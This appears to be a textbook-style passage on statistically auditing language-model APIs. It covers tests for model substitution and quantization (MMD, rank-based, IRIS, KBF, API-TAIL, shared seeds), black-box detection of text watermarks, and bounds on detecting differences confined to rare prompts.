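Hasan could run both the teacher and the student, but a customer who pays for a model through an API sees only its answers, and the provider may be serving something other than the model it advertises. The provider can quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. It can add a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written, or send some requests to a cheaper model. It can also make a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept its service from picking the most likely words. The bug went undetected for weeks, and some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

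If the developer has published the model's weights, an auditor can run a reference copy and compare its answers with the API's. This is the distinguishing game again, with the reference as system A and the API as system B. If the provider is honest, the auditor should have no advantage. It is harder to determine how much an auditor can conclude from finding no advantage.

### Comparing two sets of answers

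*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a two-sample test. The auditor fixes a set of prompts, a maximum answer length and the sampling settings, then draws N prompts at random for the reference and N for the API, and collects one answer to each. The null hypothesis is that both sets of prompt-answer pairs come from the same distribution.

The main difficulty is the number of possible answers. At every step Llama-3 picks one of 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are more than 10^255 possible answers of 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues avoid estimating the probability of whole answers. They choose a function k, called a kernel, that measures how similar two answers are, and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

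MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are independent draws from the reference, b and b′ are independent draws from the API, and E is the average. The kernel is zero for answers to different prompts, so only pairs of answers to the same prompt contribute. If the two sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. The MMD is positive if answers resemble others from their own source more than answers from the other source.

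They prefer the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" match in two positions.

An MMD estimated from samples is almost never exactly 0, even for two batches from one model. To learn how large it gets by chance, the auditor draws both batches from the reference 1,000 times and computes the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the one observed for the API. If it falls below a level fixed in advance, such as 0.05, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same. An auditor who can't collect that many reference answers can instead shuffle the answers already collected between the two batches, which may reduce the test's power.

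### Different models at distance zero

Two models can be at distance zero under the Hamming kernel without ever giving the same answer. Suppose a model replies to a medical question with "Take aspirin" or "Avoid alcohol", each half the time. An altered version replies with "Take alcohol" or "Avoid aspirin", also half the time each. Count each word as one token. Two answers from the original model match in both positions half the time and in neither position otherwise, so they have one match on average. The same holds for two answers from the altered version. An answer from the original and an answer from the altered version always match in exactly one position. The result is

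MMD = 1 + 1 − 2·1 = 0.

Yet the total variation distance is 1, and anyone who reads a single answer can tell which model wrote it.

The Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, and those frequencies are the same for both models. Gao and colleagues show that this limitation is general, because many distributions over whole answers have the same token frequencies at each position. Collecting more answers doesn't help, since the true distance under this kernel is zero.

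Other kernels do not have this defect. One counts only exact matches between whole answers, and with enough samples it detects any difference. But a few hundred long answers may contain no exact duplicates, which leaves nothing to count. Gao and colleagues gave up the guarantee of detecting any difference for a test that works better on small samples.

### Which changes the test detects

They first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Each model had to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. The reference was the model at full precision, 32 bits per weight (fp32). The altered versions had a watermark or used 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% across these changes at a 5% significance level.

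A tester who says "altered" whenever the test rejects has a distinguishing advantage of half the difference between the test's power and its false-alarm rate, which here is ½(0.774 − 0.05) = 0.36. With 250 answers from the API, the tester is therefore right about 86% of the time.

Results for individual models vary widely around the median. The table gives the power against three changes for five of the models tested, and the rate of false alarms when the full-precision model was compared with itself.

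| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With 250 answers, the test rejected the 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B as often as it rejected the original, so its measured advantage was zero, although anyone with access to the weights could see that they had changed. The advantage against the 8-bit version was about 0.015 for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.37 for the slightly older Llama-3 8B. An auditor therefore can't assume that the test will have the same power on one model as on another.

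The test was also weak against 16-bit weights (fp16). Its power there began far below the others and rose slowly with more answers, while some of the other tests reached full power once they had enough answers. The difference was therefore detectable, but the Hamming kernel was poorly suited to detecting it. Missing it matters little to most customers, since 16-bit weights are a common and accepted way of running a model, but it shows that a test of real models can have a blind spot like the one in the aspirin example.

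Larger changes were much easier to detect. The test detected further training of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after a single pass of 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It also detected every swap between different model families. It sometimes missed swaps only within the Llama family; for example, it detected a swap between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1 75% of the time. These comparisons used characters instead of tokens because models from different families divide text into tokens differently. Comparing characters makes the test weaker, but auditors of commercial APIs usually have to do so because they receive plain text.

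### Thirty-one endpoints in the summer of 2024

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model offered by one provider. The audit covered nine providers and four Llama models in July and August 2024, and eleven endpoints failed. These results apply only to the endpoints as they were then. At least one provider, Anyscale, withdrew its endpoints during the study, and others have changed theirs since.

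Whether an endpoint failed depended on the prompts. All endpoints received the Wikipedia prompts, and most of those serving the two smaller models also received coding tasks and general instructions. Some of the verdicts on the smaller models follow.

| Endpoint | Wikipedia | Coding | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Llama-3 8B | pass | pass | fail |
| Amazon, Llama-3.1 8B | fail | fail | fail |
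| Fireworks, Llama-3.1 8B | pass | fail | fail |
| Groq, Llama-3.1 8B | pass | fail | pass |
| Perplexity, both models | fail | fail | fail |
| Together.ai, both models | pass | pass | pass |

With the Wikipedia prompts alone, the audit would have found 8 failures instead of 11. Gao and colleagues suggest that coding and instruction prompts are more sensitive to changes such as quantization. The answers to these prompts were also up to five times as long, which may have contributed to the difference. Some endpoints were queried on several dates, so an endpoint may have changed between sets of prompts.

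The results for the 20 endpoints that passed also depend on the prompts. Eleven of them were tested only on the Wikipedia prompts, because they served one of the larger models or, in Anyscale's case, disappeared too early. Nobody knows how many of them would have failed on coding tasks.

Gao and colleagues also set a strict rule for failing. They repeated each test on ten samples at a 1% significance level, and an endpoint failed only if at least half of the tests rejected. If the samples are independent, an endpoint serving the claimed model has less than a one in ten million chance of failing, so a failure is very strong evidence of a difference. A pass is much weaker evidence that there is no difference. If a provider makes a change that a single test detects 30% of the time, the endpoint will still pass about 85% of the time. An endpoint with three rejections would also pass, although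 one serving the claimed model would get that many only about once in 9,000 audits.

Together.ai may have passed the audit wrongly. It was one of two providers that had disclosed changes affecting their models' output, in its case quantization, and it passed every test. The disclosure doesn't establish that the audited endpoints were quantized on the days of the audit, or with how many bits. If they were, the test missed it. That would be unsurprising, because the test detects the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time under easier conditions. The passes therefore don't show that Together.ai served these models at full precision. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper declares this and adds that nobody shared the work with any of the audited providers before publication. Nothing in the paper suggests that the connection affected the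 results, and others can repeat the analysis because the API answers are public.

A failure shows only that an endpoint's answers to these prompts differed from those of the reference at both 32 and 16 bits. It doesn't identify the cause, let alone establish an intention to deceive, and it doesn't show that the answers were worse. On the coding tasks, the size of the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two sources. Some of the differences were still large. On Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was.

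### One answer per prompt

A formatting detail can also cause a difference. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the MMD test to Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's API, and the test rejected every time. The API was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every other character by one position and ruined the position-by-position comparison. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

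Their own test compares scores for whole answers instead of comparing texts position by position. The auditor sends each prompt to the API once and to the reference model 100 times, then scores how unexpected each answer is for the reference model. The score is the average logarithm of each token's place in that model's ranking of possible next tokens. If the API serves the reference model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 reference scores. The auditor therefore checks whether the API's rank is spread evenly from lowest to highest over many prompts.

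An even spread of ranks doesn't prove that the models are the same. Different answers can have the same score. The auditor also pools ranks across prompts, so answers that rank too high on some prompts can cancel out answers that rank too low on others.

With 100 requests per audit, the test did better than MMD in most settings. Zhu and colleagues mixed the claimed model with a quantized version in every proportion from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over all proportions. For 4-bit versions, the test's average power was between 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for MMD. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, both tests had an average power below 0.10.

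Zhu and colleagues also audited live providers and counted an endpoint as different only if more than half of the repeated tests rejected. Gemma at the provider Nebius passed, with rejection rates of 31% for their test and 43% for MMD. When they ran the same model on a different type of processor, the rates were only 6% and 8%. Nebius was probably serving something slightly different from the reference, but neither test detected the difference often enough to fail the endpoint.

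### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can save money by sending only a fraction r of the requests to a cheaper model. If the claimed model gives each answer with probability P(y) and the substitute with probability R(y), customers receive answers from the mixture

Q(y) = (1 − r)·P(y) + r·R(y).

The claimed model's probabilities P and the API's probabilities Q differ by P(y) − Q(y) = r·(P(y) − R(y)) for every answer y, so the total variation distance between P and Q is r times the distance between P and R.

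If two models have a total variation distance of 0.5 and the provider replaces one with the other entirely, an ideal tester is right 75% of the time after a single answer. If the provider replaces only 10% of the answers, the distance falls to 0.05 and the tester is right 52.5% of the time, as with the fair and biased coins described earlier. About 1/TV² answers are enough in the unfavourable case, so the number needed can grow as 1/r², where r is the fraction of answers replaced. For a 10% substitution, it grows from about 4 answers to about 400. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks by a factor of r², and a 10% substitution leaves one hundredth of its value under full replacement.

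Detecting a substitute takes fewer requests if some of its answers are sufficiently untypical of the claimed model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) call such answers "tells" in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. If the substitute handles a share r of requests and a share s of its answers are tells, at least one tell appears among q requests with probability 1 − (1 − r·s)^q. With r = 0.1 and s = 1, 29 requests are enough for a 95% chance. The number of requests needed then grows only as 1/r, provided the claimed model produces tells at a rate far below r. Otherwise it grows as 1/r², and Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can avoid this when the models are sufficiently similar.

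Their audit, called IRIS, asks the API for random digits or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. A classifier trained on answers from known models scores how typical each answer is of the claimed model. Zhang and colleagues simulated partial substitution using real answers from 17 models. When 30% of the answers came from another model, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time with 80 requests. It raised a false alarm in 1.7% of the cases with no substitution.

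The 85% is an average over 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. IRIS excluded the other 54 because their answers were too similar or because the claimed model had no distinctive habits. The pairs with similar answers are close relatives, such as two Qwen3 models. A provider looking for a cheap substitute might well choose a smaller or older version of the same model. An auditor can know in advance that a pair is one of these 54, but the 85% doesn't apply to it.

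### One model, many honest settings

Zhang and colleagues also compared providers that offered the same open-weight model, and IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantization and the software that runs the model. If nearly all providers differ from one another, an auditor who requires exact equality with one reference will reject honest providers too, given enough requests.

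In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this is. They compared five models with themselves under six realistic set-ups, which varied the temperature, the hidden instructions and whether the model received retrieved documents. The MMD test raised an alarm in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and IRIS did so in 6. If the new instructions changed the distribution of the answers, the MMD test's alarm was correct, because the test checks whether two distributions are equal. But such an alarm doesn't tell a customer whether the provider has swapped the model.

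Statisticians handle this with a composite null hypothesis, which contains several distributions instead of one. The auditor lists the settings that an honest provider might use, and rejects only if the answers are incompatible with all of them. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale when they accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights. Every setting added to the list protects more honest providers but also makes a dishonest one harder to catch. A pass means that the answers are compatible with at least one permitted setting. (A related approach accepts any distance below a fixed tolerance.)

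Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), who work at the company TokenRhythm, built their audit *API-TAIL* around a composite null. Their list has 16 to 19 settings, including different temperatures, a default system prompt, penalties for repetition and some quantized weights. Hidden settings usually make all the answers a little more or less typical of the claimed model, whereas a substitute adds a few answers that are very untypical. The audit uses this difference in four steps:

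1. The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and runs the claimed model over them to find the probability it gives to each token.
2. From these probabilities the auditor calculates a score z for each answer. It is the amount by which the answer is more surprising than the model's own answers would be on average, measured in standard deviations.
3. The auditor looks for the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero. This removes the shift that all the answers share.
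4. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the number with a threshold. For each setting on the list, simulated honest audits determine a count that they exceed at most 5% of the time. The highest of these counts is the threshold.

Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 real endpoints that they had reason to consider honest. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. When they removed repetition penalties from the list of settings, the rate for short answers from the developer's own endpoint rose to 27%, so the false-alarm rate can depend heavily on which settings an auditor thinks to include.

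When 10% of the answers came from another model, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and type of answer. The three exceptions all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. In one of them, with long answers from Qwen3.6-27B on its developer's own platform, the audit never detected the substitution more than 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

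The MMD test and the rank-based test both had zero power against 10% substitution once Mei and colleagues calibrated them on the same list. A higher temperature changes the distribution of all the answers, and a threshold high enough to allow that change also allows a small share of answers from another model. Mei and colleagues had to adapt both tests to a budget of 200 requests, and their comparison favours their own method, so an independent replication would be valuable. The MMD test also had zero power in a separate check with ten answers per prompt, which is close to its original design.

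### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues try to avoid the problem by choosing prompts whose answers hardly depend on the settings. The auditor collects obscure numerical questions and keeps those that the reference model answers the same way each time, whether correctly or not. Other models often give different answers because they have learned different facts and make different errors. The auditor then asks the API the same questions and counts the answers that differ from the reference model's. The API fails if this count is significantly higher than a cautious upper estimate of the reference model's own inconsistency would allow.

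KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which one of 16 commercial models replaced another from the same or a higher price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself. Those 16 tests alone can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%, but another 28 tests in September 2026, also without a false alarm, lower this limit to about 7%. KBF also made no errors in the experiment with six set-ups. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost about $0.67 after the questions had been prepared.

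The test is less sensitive to partial substitution. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it detected the substitution 95% of the time only when at least 15% to 55% of requests went to the other model, depending on the pair of models. Fang and colleagues also check that verdicts stay stable under changes such as quantization, so a pass is no evidence that a provider serves the full-precision weights.

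On six platforms that resell access to other companies' models, 7 of 28 endpoints failed, two of them narrowly. Six of the seven were offered as Claude models. Fang and colleagues describe a failure as inconsistency with the reference on these questions, and say that finding the cause would take more evidence. They label a pass "SAME", which is easy to overinterpret. One reseller's Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed even though it deviated on 5.4% of the questions, about four times the reference's own rate of 1.3%.

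The table below summarises how the newer methods handle partial substitution. Its figures come from different models and prompts, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Requests or questions per audit | Detection of partial substitution | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | 100 requests | 39–64% on average over all shares, 4-bit substitutes | 5% by design |
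| IRIS (Zhang and colleagues) | 80 requests | 85% at a share of 30%, without the most similar pairs | 1.7% |
| KBF (Fang and colleagues) | 105–681 questions per round, two rounds | 95% at shares of 15–55%, depending on the pair | 0 of 16 (one round, full substitution) |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | 200 requests | 0–100% at a share of 10%, median 99% | at most 6.9% per endpoint |

### Providers that notice an audit, and shared seeds

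All these calculations assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognises an audit may handle its requests differently, and a pass would then describe only the answers that auditors receive. Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations to make audits harder to recognise, though they acknowledge that they have not tested whether a provider could still notice. Fang and colleagues offer no guarantee against a provider that recognises every question.

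Karvonen and colleagues fix the randomness in advance, which gives the provider less freedom in which tokens it returns. To choose a token, a model computes a number for each candidate. Common software then adds random noise to these numbers and picks the highest. The noise comes from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. If the provider and the auditor agree on a seed, the auditor can calculate which token should have come next. When both parties are honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The rest differ because processors round numbers differently, and the provider's token is then usually a close runner-up. The auditor measures how far each token's noisy number falls below the expected token's and averages this gap over many tokens.

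The two coins show why this helps so much. Suppose the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 determines the flips of both coins. The fair coin lands heads when the number is below 0.50, and the biased one when it is below 0.55. An auditor who knows the sequence can predict every flip of the fair coin, and the biased coin differs from that prediction in 5% of flips. After 59 flips of the biased coin, the auditor has a 95% chance of having seen a mismatch. Without the sequence, 1,000 flips gave an accuracy of 94%. The coins' probabilities of heads are the same as before, but this auditor has information that a black-box tester lacks.

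With shared seeds, Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999, from 300 tokens of output. The MMD test used up to 12,500 tokens from each source (250 answers of up to 50 tokens) to reach its median power of 77.4%. However, the shared-seed method requires the provider to use the agreed seed and sampling procedure. For open-weight models, an auditor can do without a seed by setting the temperature to 0, which removes the deliberate randomness.

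Even with this method, the auditor must decide which differences to permit. Karvonen and colleagues permitted two types of processor and tried to detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary differences between the processors made this change hard to detect. When the provider and auditor used the same type, detection was about as good as for Llama 3.1 8B, where a few thousand tokens were enough.

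## Watermarked text: no signal in one answer, a clear signal in many

A text watermark works much like a shared-seed audit, except that the provider keeps the seed secret. The provider uses a secret key to generate the random numbers that pick each token, and anyone who has the key can later check whether a text fits those numbers. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which the players read their rolls from the digits of pi instead of throwing a die. The moves still look random, but someone who knows pi could recognise the game from a record of its moves.

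Without the key, a tester may have no advantage at all from one answer and still be almost certain after ten.

### How a single answer can hide a mark

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, call a watermark distortion-free if every single answer has exactly the original model's distribution, averaged over the secret key. Write ξ for the key, a sequence of random numbers, and P(y) for the probability that the original model gives answer y. The requirement is

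Pr(the marked model gives y) = P(y) for every y, where the probability is over the random choice of ξ.

A simple watermark can leave the distribution of an answer unchanged. Suppose the model has only two tokens, 0 and 1, and gives 1 with probability p at the next step. The provider takes the next number from the key, u, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if u is at most p, and 0 otherwise. The output is then 1 with probability p, just as it would be without a watermark. If every token uses a fresh number, the whole answer also has its original distribution.

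The mark is still easy to find with the key. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, give each token a score of ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. The average score is 1 for text unrelated to the key and 1 + ln 2 · H for marked text, where H is the entropy of the choice in bits. A forced choice has zero entropy, so it carries no mark. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, so its average score in marked text is about 1.69. Over 100 such choices, marked text scores about 69 points more than unmarked text, whose total has a standard deviation of 10.

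### A secret bit

Many answers share one key, which is a problem for the provider. In the smallest example, the key is a single bit. The provider draws it once, with equal chances of 0 and 1, and every marked answer begins with it. The unmarked model draws a new first bit for each answer. Marked and unmarked answers are otherwise alike.

A single answer begins with 0 half the time whichever system wrote it. The total variation distance is therefore 0, and no tester can be right more than half the time. Two marked answers always begin with the same bit, whereas two unmarked answers do so only half the time. A tester who guesses "marked" when the two bits match is right every time for the marked model and half the time for the unmarked one, or 3/4 of the time overall. With q answers, all the first bits from the unmarked model match with probability 2^(1−q), so the accuracy is

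½ · 1 + ½ · (1 − 2^(1−q)) = 1 − 2^(−q).

Five answers give an accuracy of 97% and ten give 99.9%.

The bound for independent samples, 1 − (1 − TV)^q, would give a distance of zero for any number of answers. It fails here because the marked answers aren't independent, since a tester who has seen one first bit knows all the others. The answers become independent if the secret bit is held fixed. For either value of the bit, the distance from the unmarked model is then ½ on one answer, and the bound for q answers is 1 − 2^(−q). When the tester doesn't know the bit, the true distance is 1 − 2^(1−q). A tester who already knew the bit could reach the same distance with one fewer answer, because a tester who doesn't know it in effect uses the first answer to learn the bit and the rest to check it.

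The zero at q = 1 is also an average over keys, while a real service usually keeps its key for some time. A tester who guesses "marked" whenever an answer begins with 1 is right 75% of the time if the secret bit is 1 and 25% of the time if it is 0, so an evaluator who runs 1,000 one-answer rounds against the same deployment will measure an advantage of about 0.25, not zero. A classifier trained on labelled answers from that deployment would learn the bit and then be right 75% of the time on a single new answer, because its training answers work like extra queries.

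### Undetectable watermarks

If every answer in Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme started at the same point in the key, a repeated prompt would always get the same reply, which is an extreme form of the same problem. They therefore start each answer at a random point in a long key sequence. As long as no part of the sequence is used twice, any number of answers together have the model's original distribution. A longer key makes reuse rarer, but also makes the watermark slower to check and somewhat weaker.

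Christ and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a watermark undetectable if every efficient tester without the key has a negligible advantage, even if the tester sends many prompts and chooses each one in the light of earlier answers. The tester may also query the original, unmarked model openly. Their construction meets this standard by giving each answer its own seed:

1. The model picks its first tokens with ordinary randomness and keeps count of how many bits of randomness it has used.
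2. When the count passes a set number λ, the tokens so far become the seed.
3. From then on, a function with a secret key turns the seed and the position of each token into a number u, which picks the token as before.
4. To check a text, the detector tries each possible opening as the seed and looks for an unusually high score in the rest.

Two answers use the same numbers only if they have the same opening. With λ = 100, the chance that any two of a million answers share an opening is below 10^(−18). The guarantee also requires that the function's outputs look random to any efficient tester, which is possible if one-way functions exist.

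This protection has drawbacks. Short or predictable answers stay unmarked, and Christ and colleagues prove that no undetectable watermark can avoid this. Kuditipudi and colleagues object that someone can break the mark by changing a single word in the opening. For images, *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* describes a scheme with the same guarantee and reports that it preserved image quality in experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The text watermarks that researchers have tested most are easier to find.

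### Finding a watermark without the key

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for three families of text watermark. The tester can only send prompts and read answers. Each test checks for a feature that a watermarked model's answers share.

Red-Green schemes use the key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then make the green ones more likely, so they are not distortion-free. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random fruit from a list of four, and collects 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations of ten sentence openings and nine digits. If the last few tokens used by the watermark include only the digits, the same digits shift the choice of fruit in the same way, whatever the opening. The test checks for this pattern by comparing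 the results with versions shuffled among the combinations.

Fixed-Sampling schemes include the one by Kuditipudi and colleagues. If the key has n starting points, the model can give at most n different answers to one prompt. After q queries, the expected number of different answers is

n · (1 − (1 − 1/n)^q).

With n = 2,048, a tester who asks a watermarked model for the start of a story 1,000 times should see about 791 different texts, while an unmarked model would write 1,000 different texts if they are long enough. The chance of at least one exact repeat from the watermarked model passes 50% at 54 answers.

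Cache-Augmented schemes keep a list of the token sequences they have already used as context. When one comes up again, the model picks the next token without the watermark. This prevents the repetition that reveals the secret bit, but it means that answers can differ depending on whether the context is in the cache. The tester asks the model to repeat a random string and then choose between two fruits. After the first query, the string is in the cache, so 75 further answers show the model's preference without the watermark. The tester then collects 75 answers with the cache cleared before each one, by waiting or switching accounts, and compares the two sets.

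| Family | What the answers share | Queries | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Green | A key that favours certain words after certain others | about 9,000 | under $3 |
| Fixed-Sampling | A key sequence of limited length | 1,000 | $0.28 |
| Cache-Augmented | A list of contexts already used | 150 | $0.10 |

The costs are estimates based on GPT-4o's prices in November 2024. On seven open-weight models, the Fixed-Sampling test detected the watermark in every run at a 5% significance level. The Cache-Augmented test always detected the strongest variant, but detected weaker ones as little as 56% of the time. The Red-Green test was usually reliable, but on Qwen2-7B its median p-value was above 0.05 for two of the eight settings. It therefore missed those watermarks, which the researchers had added themselves, at least half the time.

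### What a negative result covers

Gloaguen and colleagues also ran all three tests on the commercial APIs for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. None of the nine results was significant, with p-values from 0.135 to 0.998, and they conclude only that they found no evidence of a watermark. The tests cover three families of watermark, and the researchers had to guess some details, such as that a cache would clear after 1,000 seconds. The tests have no guaranteed power, and a small change to a scheme can hide it. In one experiment with a Fixed-Sampling watermark and a key length of 2,048, switching the watermark off for 5% of tokens raised the p-value to 0.65.

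None of the three providers had claimed to watermark these APIs, so there was no way to check whether the tests had missed anything. That changed in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Like the older Red-Green schemes, SynthID-Text favours certain words after certain others, though it works differently, and the Red-Green test had found it on a Gemma model. Anthropic says readers can't distinguish marked text from unmarked text. That would still be true if a statistical test could find the mark across thousands of answers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, only eligible organisations, such as regulators and law enforcement, can use its detector.

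Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran the Red-Green test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations, without access to that detector, and never found a watermark. If Claude's watermark is about as strong as the standard version, a shortage of answers is unlikely to explain this result. The test detected the standard watermark on a small Qwen model in all 30 trials with only three answers per combination, and the Claude runs had five to thirteen.

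One possible explanation is how the software handles repeats. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a token if the few tokens before it have already appeared in the same order. The public code checks only the answer for such repeats, but Desyatirikov changed one copy to check the prompt too. Because the test spells out its digits in the prompt, the changed copy never marked the choice of fruit. The test result was the same as for a model with no watermark, although the watermark was still active elsewhere, and no number of extra queries could have changed this. Desyatirikov does not know whether Claude's version works this way.

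More queries may also fail to reveal a weak watermark. SynthID-Text normally combines several keys, nine in these experiments. With only one key, the test detected the watermark in 7% of trials with 100 answers per combination and 13% with 1,000. The test compares the watermark's effect with the natural variation between sentence openings, and that variation does not shrink with more answers.

In a redesigned test, Desyatirikov gave the models a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked them to write it without spaces, so that the compact number first appeared in the answer. Nine versions of the number differed only in the last digit. After adjustment for the sentence opening, the share of Fable's answers with the most common fruit varied by 0.57 depending on that digit. It varied by only 0.07 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 on Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not yet list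 as marked. Each model gave between 2,300 and 5,900 answers.

This looks like a watermark, but Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused much more often for some last digits than for others. That made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. A Qwen model with no watermark also showed a variation of 0.59 in the same test, so a model's ordinary preferences can produce an effect of this size.

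The best evidence came in November 2026, after Anthropic added Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 to its list of marked models. Sonnet's variation rose from 0.12 to 0.47 on identical prompts, with no refusals, and its preferences followed the last digit in nearly the same way as Fable's. Ordinary preferences can't easily explain such a change in the same model, unless Anthropic changed something else about it at the same time. Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's results too. Haiku's variation rose only to 0.13, too little to count as a detection. If Anthropic's list is correct, the redesigned test missed Haiku's watermark for reasons unknown outside the company.

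With a provider's help, this kind of before-and-after comparison could become routine. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes giving a trusted auditor a switch that turns the watermark on and off without revealing the key. The switch is meant for checking whether a particular text carries the watermark, but it would also let the auditor compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers from the same model.

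### Caches, seeds and memories

The secret bit is one example of a hidden state, meaning anything that a system keeps from one query to the next and that affects its answers. Suppose that the state S stays fixed and that the answers are independent once S is known. Write P(y|S) for the probability of answer y in state S. Two answers to the same prompt are then identical more often, on average over the possible states, than two independent draws from the overall distribution. The difference is

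Σ Var(P(y|S)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers and the variance is over the states. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the state has no effect on the answers to that prompt. For the secret bit it is ½, because two marked answers always match and two unmarked ones match half the time. With long answers, exact matches may be so rare that the difference is too small to measure, and a tester has to compare some feature of the answers instead.

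Ordinary engineering can have the same effect as a watermark. An API might save money by storing its reply to each prompt and returning it whenever the prompt is repeated. If the stored replies come from the claimed model, each has the right distribution. An audit that sends every prompt once, as the rank-based test does, can't detect the cache, but sending one open-ended prompt twice would probably reveal it. Repeating a prompt also reveals a server that starts every request from the same random seed.

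Repeating a prompt is less useful for testing a system with a memory, because each query changes the system's state. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may answer a new user exactly as one without a memory would. To detect the difference, a tester has to mention something in one conversation and ask about it in a later one. A tester who opens a new account for every prompt would never detect it, no matter how many prompts they send.

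## Differences that appear only on rare prompts

A tester who never sends a prompt on which two models differ won't notice the difference. Suppose a developer updates a model, and the new version gives the same answers with the same probabilities to every prompt outside a small set. Srivastava shows that if a test prompt falls in that set with probability e, the total variation distance between the versions on one query is at most e. It is exactly e if the versions never give the same answer to a prompt in the set.

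For q independent queries, the bound used earlier for the two coins puts the total variation distance at no more than 1 − (1 − e)^q. Any tester's advantage is therefore at most

½ · (1 − (1 − e)^q).

The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one of the q prompts falls in the set. With e = 1/10,000 and q = 1,000, this probability is about 9.5%, so the advantage stays below 0.048. No classifier, judge or human expert could exceed that limit with these prompts. Yet if users sent a million similar prompts, the difference would appear about 100 times.

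### What a clean test rules out

The chance that q independent prompts all miss the set is (1 − e)^q, which is never more than exp(−qe). To keep it below a chosen value h, ln(1/h)/e prompts are enough. For e = 0.001 and a 95% chance of detection, that is 2,996 prompts. (Srivastava presents the formula as a minimum, but it is slightly cautious, and 2,995 would do.)

| Share of prompts in the set (e) | Prompts for 95% detection | Prompts for 99% detection | Expected cases in a million prompts |
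|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 461 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,958 | 46,052 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 1 |

An evaluator usually doesn't know the true rate e and has to infer an upper limit on it from a test that found no events. The probability of no events in n independent trials is (1 − e)^n, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. Zero events in n trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 prompts without a difference, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million prompts. The exact bound is a little lower for small n, so 16 KBF tests without a false alarm gave an upper bound of about 17% instead of 19%.

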